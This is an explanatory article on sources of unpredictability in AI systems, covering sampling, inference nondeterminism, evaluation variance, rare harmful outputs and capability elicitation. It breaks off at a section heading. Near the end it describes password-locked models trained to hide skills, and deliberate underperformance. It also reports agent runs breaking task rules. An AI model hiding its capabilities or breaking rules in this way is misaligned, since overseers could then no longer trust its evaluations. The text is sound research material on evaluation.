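# Sampling randomness, capability uncertainty, goal uncertainty and strategic unpredictability in AI systems

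## What does it mean to call an AI system unpredictable?

An AI system is unpredictable when someone who wants to know in advance what it will do can find out only roughly or not at all. The term covers at least four situations. The system may choose its outputs partly by chance. It may have capabilities that nobody knows about. Nobody may be sure what goal, if any, lies behind its behaviour. Or the system may benefit from being hard to predict. It is useful to distinguish these situations mainly because they have different remedies. An engineer who runs the same test a hundred times will learn how much the system's answers vary by chance, but she may learn nothing about its goal.

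Most of the systems in question run on language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. A run is one complete attempt by a system at a task, from the prompt to the final output or action. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. It can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given situation, or probabilistic, for example choosing a particular action 70% of the time.

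An agent is a system that acts over many steps, usually through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model's output includes commands, which other software carries out, and the results become part of the model's input for the next step. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. A run may contain hundreds of steps, so one different token near the start can lead to a different command and result, and change the rest of the run.

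### Unpredictable for whom, and about what?

In *Randomness is Unpredictability* (2005), the philosopher Antony Eagle describes prediction in terms of a predictor with limited precision of observation and limited computing power. The predictor accepts a theory of the system, observes its current state as well as he can, and uses both to get a probability for each state the system might be in at a later time. He adopts these probabilities as his degrees of belief. An event is unpredictable for him if its probability is below 1.

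That standard is easy to meet, and Eagle allows for degrees of unpredictability above it. He defines randomness as the maximum degree. An event is random for a predictor when observing the current state does not change the probability that the theory alone gives it. The standard example is tossing a fair coin, where the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half even if the predictor has a record of all the past tosses.

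On this account, unpredictability depends on who is predicting as well as on the system. Eagle's best illustration is the statistician Ronald Fisher's tea experiment. A woman claims she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea, and the experimenters hand her eight cups, four of each sort, in a shuffled order. The order has to be random for her but not for the experimenters, who need to know it to interpret the result. Similarly, chatbot software normally draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which computes numbers from a starting value called the seed. The reply looks random to a user, but an engineer who has the model and the seed could in principle work it out beforehand, setting aside numerical effects in the serving system.

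She would probably do it by running a copy, which Eagle calls prediction by cheating. He excludes using a system to simulate its own future because he wants a prediction to be a judgement that rests on a theory. Testers ordinarily run copies of AI systems because nobody has a theory that gives a large model's reply to a new prompt without running the model. This is a good method, but without the seed a copy's run is only one of many possible draws, and testing covers only the prompts that somebody thought to try.

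Whether an AI system is unpredictable depends as much on what is being predicted as on who is predicting it. Rudner and Toner (2024) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct answers to the same question, although each requires a different prediction of the next word. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Paris" in 60% of runs, "It's" in 25% and "The" in 15%, but always names the right city. Even the best forecast of the first word will be wrong in 40% of runs, while a forecast that the model will name Paris will always be right.

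With agents, the gap between how well we can predict the next action and how well we can predict the final outcome can be much wider. Eagle discusses an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which a chess player faces a far stronger opponent. The player can foresee only the opponent's most obvious moves, but he can still foresee that he will lose. Eagle thinks the moves are not random for the player, who believes that his opponent reasons and plans and so accepts no theory that treats the moves as random. Judgements of randomness also belong to a community of predictors, which includes the opponent, and the opponent can predict his own play. Finally, the player may come to understand the moves afterwards, which never happens with coin tosses.

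A third thing to predict is how often a behavior occurs over many runs. Rates can be predictable even when single events are not. In Eagle's examples, nobody can say when it will rain or which two fish will mate, but the distribution of rainfall and the frequencies of matings follow reliable rules. An AI system's propensity is how often it does something in a given kind of situation, whatever the cause. A tester can know a propensity quite precisely without being able to predict the next run.

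Not everyone equates randomness with unpredictability. Eagle himself separates them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, where he applies randomness primarily to sequences of outcomes and chance to the processes that produce them. He notes that people are not perfectly predictable, but that it would be wrong to say they act randomly. His account of prediction still holds under this distinction, as does the chess example's warning that an observer can easily mistake a gap in their own knowledge for randomness in the machine.

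### The four kinds

Sampling randomness is variation between runs of the same model on the same input, caused by the random choice of tokens or by numerical effects in the serving system. If a user asks a chatbot for a cat's name in two separate conversations, using the same words, it will often suggest different names.

Capability uncertainty is an observer's ignorance of what a system can achieve when people have set it up well and its behaviour is aimed at the task. A bookkeeper who has only used an AI assistant to draft letters does not know whether it could reconcile a year of accounts. One failed attempt would not show that it can't, since the cause might be her instructions or the lack of a spreadsheet tool.

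Goal uncertainty is an observer's ignorance of which goal, if any, explains a system's behaviour. A goal here is an outcome that the behaviour serves to bring about across varied situations. For example, if a shopping assistant recommends the more expensive of two kettles, its recommendations might generally serve the customer's needs or the shop's profit, and this one is consistent with either goal.

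Strategic unpredictability is unpredictability that an agent adopts because being predicted would put it at a disadvantage. A phone game that plays rock-paper-scissors well picks each move at random with equal probability, because an opponent who spotted a pattern could use it to win more often.

The four terms describe different kinds of things. Sampling randomness describes the system and the software that runs it. Capability uncertainty and goal uncertainty describe the observer, and they can disappear when the observer learns something, even if the system stays the same. Strategic unpredictability is distinguished by the reason for it. A single episode can therefore fit several of these categories, or provide too little evidence to classify it. Rudner and Toner recount a dialogue in which ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, then switched to the sailfish, then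 went back to the falcon. Each reply came after a longer conversation than the one before, so the changed input, and not only sampling randomness, could explain the switches. The transcript alone also cannot show whether the model lacked the right answer or merely failed to produce it. Measuring the sampling randomness would require asking the model the opening question many times in fresh conversations.

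### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians and engineers have long divided uncertainty into two broader kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome of a known random process. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the process itself. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) describes the first as uncertainty about what a random sample from the distribution will be, and the second as uncertainty about which distribution is the relevant one.

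*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no book contains the result of the coin toss.

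Often one can postpone a decision or gather more information, and then the source of the uncertainty behind a 50% forecast matters a good deal. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide immediately. *It's all in your head* (2026) supports the respectable view that the source doesn't matter to the forecast itself, arguing that a probability always expresses a rational degree of belief, even when the cause of the uncertainty is chance.

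Two hypothetical coins illustrate the difference. The fair coin lands heads half the time. The lopsided coin comes from a maker who produces equal numbers of two kinds that look alike, one landing heads 1% of the time and the other 99%. The forecast probability of heads is the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely one thinks each is (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* derives this from the rules of probability). For the lopsided coin, that gives 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.50, the same forecast as for the fair coin.

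If each coin is tossed once and both land heads, the forecast of heads on the fair coin's next toss is still 50%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lopsided coin is the kind that lands heads 99% of the time is 0.5 × 0.99 / 0.50 = 0.99. The forecast of heads on its next toss is therefore 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802, or 98.02%.

The general formula behind this is the law of total variance. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, let Y be the result, and let θ stand for the hypothesis about which process is at work. Then

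Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]).

Total variance is the sum of an aleatoric part, which is the average variance within each hypothesis, and an epistemic part, which is the variance between the hypotheses' forecasts.

| | Fair coin | Lopsided coin |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of heads before any toss | 50% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Within hypotheses | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Between hypotheses | 0 | 0.2401 |
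| Forecast after one head | 50% | 98.02% |

Observing the single head reduces the lopsided coin's between-hypothesis term from 0.2401 to about 0.0095 and leaves the within-hypothesis term at 0.0099. In entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, the same split is H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ), where I is the mutual information between result and hypothesis. Before any toss, the fair coin has 1 bit within hypotheses and none between them, while the lopsided coin has about 0.08 within and 0.92 between.

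The comparison changes again if the forecaster is predicting a rate. Over n independent tosses, the within-hypothesis variance of the average falls to 1/n of its single-toss value, while the between-hypothesis variance stays the same. Before the first toss, a forecaster can say that a thousand tosses of the fair coin will almost certainly give between 45% and 55% heads, but can say only that the lopsided coin's share will be near 1% or near 99%.

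### The line depends on what the observer knows

One objection is that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that somebody who knew the exact speed, spin and position of a tossed coin could forecast the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric would become epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same thing with data. Two classes of object may overlap when a learner records one measurement of each object, leaving some cases uncertain, but separate cleanly once it records a second. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) conclude in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that the label depends on whether the person building the model sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice*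 (2026) goes further and calls the boundary a decision about where to stop refining, rather than a property of the world.

The objection is correct, and it applies directly to AI systems that sample tokens with a pseudo-random generator. For a user, the variation from sampling belongs in the within-hypothesis term. For somebody who has the generator's code and knows everything except the seed, the seed is one more unknown fact, so the same variation belongs in the between-hypothesis term. The boundary depends on the observer, but it isn't arbitrary. Both terms have definite values once we specify who is predicting, what that person can observe and which hypotheses are under consideration. An outside tester who can send prompts but cannot see the seed can therefore separate chance from ignorance, as long as she states that the division is specific to her position.

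Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic uncertainty" means. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of them. The lopsided coin is nearly the same case, and the variance and entropy formulas both measure disagreement. That suits forecasting, because two hypotheses that disagree completely make prediction harder than fifty that agree.

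Kirchhof and colleagues also report that attempts to estimate the two parts separately inside machine-learning models often fail, because the two estimates rise and fall almost together (rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999). Those attempts concern a model's uncertainty about the world, whereas calling an AI system unpredictable concerns an observer's uncertainty about the model. The two can easily differ, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in every run is unreliable but entirely predictable. Still, the high correlations make it risky to estimate the two parts of an observer's uncertainty from the model's own scores.

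*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although people often describe it as the part that more data will remove. In the proof's example, a hidden binary fact completely determines the outcome, so no chance is involved, but the ordinary data contain no information about that fact. Any amount of such data leaves the full bit of uncertainty in place, while one observation of a different kind removes it.

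The shopping assistant could be such a case. If the more profitable kettle always suits the customer better too, a million recommendations fit both goals equally well. A single recommendation where the more profitable product suits the customer less would be better evidence of which goal the assistant has. So "run more tests" is poor advice for epistemic uncertainty unless someone has checked that the hypotheses predict different results on those tests.

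### Where the four kinds fall

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against confusing the source of uncertainty with its nature, since classifying by one can produce different groups than classifying by the other. The four kinds are distinguished mostly by source, so each need not fall under only one of the two terms.

For an observer without the seed, sampling randomness contributes to the within-hypothesis term. Capability uncertainty and goal uncertainty contribute to the between-hypothesis term. In practice both terms are usually present, because a hypothesis about capability is usually a hypothesis about a success rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bookkeeper thinks it equally likely that her assistant reconciles the accounts correctly in 20% of runs or in 80%. Her forecast for the next run is 50%, and the total variance is 0.25. Of this, 0.09 is between-hypothesis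 variance, which comes from her uncertainty about the assistant's capability. The other 0.16 is within-hypothesis variance, which would remain even if she knew the true rate.

Strategic unpredictability is hard to classify because when an agent mixes its actions at random, the variation belongs in the within-hypothesis term even though a goal causes it. An opponent who knows that the rock-paper-scissors program throws each option a third of the time already knows everything that would help, but still cannot predict the next throw better than chance. If an agent instead follows a fixed plan and conceals it, the observer lacks a fact, so the uncertainty belongs in the between-hypothesis term. A toy programmed to throw at random only because that was easiest would produce the same variance as the rock-paper-scissors program, but the two would respond differently to a change in the stakes. If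 every win with rock counts double for both players, the mix that no opponent can exploit becomes a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. A program that mixes in order to win should move towards those proportions, while the toy will keep throwing each option a third of the time.

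## How much of the variation between runs comes from sampling?

In a language model, chance enters during decoding, the process that turns the model's output into text one token at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the person running the model can usually set. Lowering the temperature widens the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability, and raising it does the opposite.

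Suppose a chatbot is about to name a cat and gives "Luna" a score of 2, "Milo" 1 and "Biscuit" 0. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1, nucleus sampling at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 73.1% |
| Milo | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 26.9% |
| Biscuit | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

Halving the temperature makes "Biscuit" almost six times rarer, while nucleus sampling (last column) rules it out. Nucleus sampling comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which found that the least likely tokens are an unreliable source of text. The method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen level, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales those of the kept tokens to sum to 1 (*What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, 2021).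 At a level of 0.9, it keeps only "Luna" and "Milo", which together have 91%. The level can be much higher in practice, which removes fewer tokens. AWS's *Request and Response*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, gives a default of 0.999.

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so the cat is Luna every time. Softmax approaches the same result as T falls towards zero, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature zero". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* also found that always aiming for the most likely text makes the writing bland or repetitive. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore any temperature the user sets, so their users can no longer ask for greedy decoding this way.

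### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

The same prompt often produces different texts even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 1,000 responses from a large open model to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", all generated with greedy decoding. There were 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences arose later in the texts.

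The cause is rounding. Computers store most of these numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so a different order can change a score slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this may change which one scores higher.

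The order of the additions changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes because that is faster.

Another common explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab thinks is mostly wrong, is that a processor works on many parts of a sum in parallel and the parts finish in an unpredictable order. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, by Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues, gives this explanation. The Lab's researchers note that repeating one matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time, and that the standard computation of a model's scores contains no operation whose result depends on which part finishes first. If a server received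 exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would return exactly the same replies. The other requests in a batch are hidden from the user, like the seed of a random number generator, but an operator could record them.

Thinking Machines Lab then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a small model on one GPU, ordinary software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved kernel took 42.

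Estimates of how much repeatable output slows a server vary a lot. In one case described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to go through the slow kernels too. The paper suggests that this may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. These programs choose a kernel according to the batch, so Xin and colleagues fixed only the values that determine the choice and kept the fast kernels. Their version took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the dimensions of the batch instead and reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%. The slowdown can therefore be made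 much smaller, but repeatable output still isn't the default. When Xin and colleagues ran one of the programs with its standard settings and changed only the load on the server, they got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

### How much rounding affects test scores

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference under a different title), Yuan, Li and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

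In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for one reasoning model and 4.60 for the other. It was 1.71 and 1.92 for the two non-reasoning models. In FP32, a much more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was practically zero for all four.

The figure of 9.15 somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the competition has only 30 problems and each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. The exact text was far harder to predict than the overall score, since the wording of the answer differed between set-ups for more than 90% of those problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

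Reasoning models are more vulnerable because their most likely tokens are often almost tied, and long answers give more opportunities for the top token to change. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. FP32 makes such a change unlikely, but roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently.

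Yuan and colleagues also tried ordinary random sampling, running the first reasoning model 16 times on the competition in each of six set-ups. The standard deviation of the six averages was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. They attribute this spread largely to limited precision, but rounding has little effect in FP32, so the random draw of tokens probably accounts for most of the 1.2 points and some of the 1.7. Rounding matters most to someone who has turned sampling off and expects an exact repeat.

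### How small differences grow over long runs

An early difference between runs can grow much more over an agent's many steps than in a single answer. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check agents' solutions to 500 real software problems. They repeated the whole benchmark ten times for each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (the model's recommended setting and zero). The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

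Their comparison of temperatures is the most direct evidence of how much of an agent's variation comes from sampling. The table gives the standard deviation of the score in percentage points.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
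| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Turning off random token sampling by setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairings. Ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the table doesn't show that temperature zero makes scores less stable. But the results make it unlikely that token sampling is the main cause of the variation between runs.

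Either sampling or rounding can produce the first token that differs between two runs, and the difference then grows as the run continues. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, which is a small delay in a long run. In one case at temperature zero, two runs on a problem in the Django web framework were identical for 93 tokens, then one began "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and solved the problem.

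Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well an agent performs. In the nano-agent harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and only 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both settings. The DeepSWE-preview result gives some support to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference in general. A tester who switches to greedy decoding to reduce variation between runs may measure a weaker system than the one people use.

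A stable average can hide a lot of variation in individual tasks. In the R2E-Gym harness at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview solves 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so the result depends on the run for 37.4% of the problems. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases and found that 15 always passed, 1 always failed, and 16 passed on some runs and failed on others, while the agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Results on longer office tasks can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

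Some of the variation between runs has causes other than sampling. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists causes such as plugin errors, time-outs, repeated requests and changes in the outside services an agent uses. If a website is down during one of two runs, the agent receives different input, and the two runs no longer test the same thing. To separate these causes from sampling, evaluators would have to record what the tools returned and replay it in later runs.

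Comparisons based on a few runs are unreliable, whatever causes the variation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two systems at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about 15.7 × σ²/δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation of the score. At the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 1.5 points, each system needs 9 runs to detect a difference of two points and 36 to detect a difference of one.

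In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Like most people who use such agents, they used models hosted by outside companies, so the variation they measured includes the effects of any changes those companies made between runs.

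### Rare events and rates

Ten of those 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Anyone who looked at only three runs, picked at random, would have had about a 91% chance of seeing no rule-breaking. One therefore needs to estimate how often a behavior occurs, even if it hasn't happened yet.

If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the event never occurs, the upper 95% confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For 300 runs the bound is 0.99%, and for any large n it is approximately 3/n. A tester who sees no event in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but has no basis for claiming that it is much lower.

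If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 99.7% chance that her 300 runs will show no events, but a million uses will produce about ten. She would need around 300,000 runs without an event to lower the upper bound to 1 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that her test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, and that each run provides new evidence. The second assumption fails if she runs a perfectly repeatable system 300 times on one prompt, because every run after the first only repeats the same observation.

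In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from fewer tests. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that an output shows the behaviour in question. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually look safe in a test that records one answer, but its elicitation probability is still informative. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

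Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same factor. Suppose Q is 0.0001 for 100 prompts and 0.001 for 1,000. Using natural logarithms, −log Q is 9.21 and then 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the forecast is Q = 0.0056 for 10,000 prompts and Q = 0.02 for 100,000. The worst prompt in the largest set would succeed about once in fifty attempts, although no prompt in the small set came close to that rate.

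In practice they fit the line to the ten highest values in a test set. In one experiment they used 100 to 1,000 prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it would do in a real task.

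A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but a developer learns even less about rare events from a clean test of a few hundred prompts. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability that models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that it varied substantially between sets of prompts as well as between models.

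Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed to measure a small probability for a single prompt. They adjust a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. If the copy is a hundred times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a hundredth of an event. The method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure probabilities near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

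### What is left when the randomness is gone

A company could combine greedy decoding with batch-invariant kernels to get a chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. It could check a reply once and rely on it until it changed the model or the software. But customers would keep sending unchecked prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In a repeatable system, such a change can make the chatbot always give a harmful answer to a reworded request, even though it always refuses the original. The company would still see harmful replies at some rate, because it can't predict which prompts will arrive.

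Greedy decoding also doesn't remove unlikely outputs from the model's distribution. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful answer with greedy decoding | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
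| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could inflate the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would produce at least one hit on about 63% of the requests. Olmo-3-7B had hits on only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than that, at least on that model's answers. The judge's mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

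For a company running a service, greedy decoding can be an improvement, because an output that is never selected does no harm. But on the 1.6% of requests where the greedy answer is harmful (about five of the 313), the user will get that answer every time. For a tester, greedy decoding mainly removes information, because it makes Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe and hides that both models assign some probability to harmful answers for most of the requests. Anyone who downloads either model can set the temperature back to 1 and keep asking.

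## Why is it hard to establish what an AI system can do?

A bookkeeper who wonders what her AI assistant can do may be asking what it could do at best if somebody set it up properly, whether it will get this year's accounts right, or what next year's version will be able to do. Evidence that answers one of these questions is often little help with the others. For example, an assistant that passes an accountancy exam knows a lot about accounts, but it may still fail to process one supplier's messy invoices correctly.

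### The best an existing model can do

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that people use to bring out a model's best performance. Let s(e) be a model's success rate on a task under elicitation method e. Its capability is the highest rate that any method would produce, so

capability = maxₑ s(e) ≥ s(e₁),

where e₁ is the method the testers happened to use. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the successes are genuine, which they aren't if the model saw the answers in training or exploited a fault in the scoring program.

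The gap between the bound and the capability can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The score measures how efficiently the player uses moves compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, gives the model's scores with two harnesses. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

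| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The main difference between the harnesses is memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations to fit the available space. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. The best run on the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness.

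OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirm that these settings matter.

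ARC Prize still reports both numbers, and both are useful. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up, which makes the comparison between models fair. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, which is closer to capability as defined here. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

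### Finding a skill that somebody has hidden

Testers rarely know how much of a model's capability they have failed to elicit, because they don't know its full extent. One way around this is to hide a known skill in a model and see which methods recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when a prompt began and ended with a password, and a weak model's answers otherwise. Most of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the models would learn to respond only to the right one.

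A tester without the password sees a weak model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on a few good worked answers often restored the full skill. Training on one hidden skill could also unlock others, even ones with a different password. When testers could only grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) often worked too, though less reliably.

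Those results were encouraging, but a skill hidden behind a password may be unusually easy to recover. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built a tougher password lock for *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Better prompting still recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered it for writing code. An outside tester who can send prompts but cannot retrain the model may therefore miss a skill that its developer would find.

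In both experiments, the researchers knew that the models had the skills. If training improves an ordinary model's score, the tester must also determine whether the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. A large gain from a few examples suggests an existing skill, because a few examples are rarely enough to teach anything difficult. It does not show whether the model had been underperforming deliberately.

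### When the test is too easy

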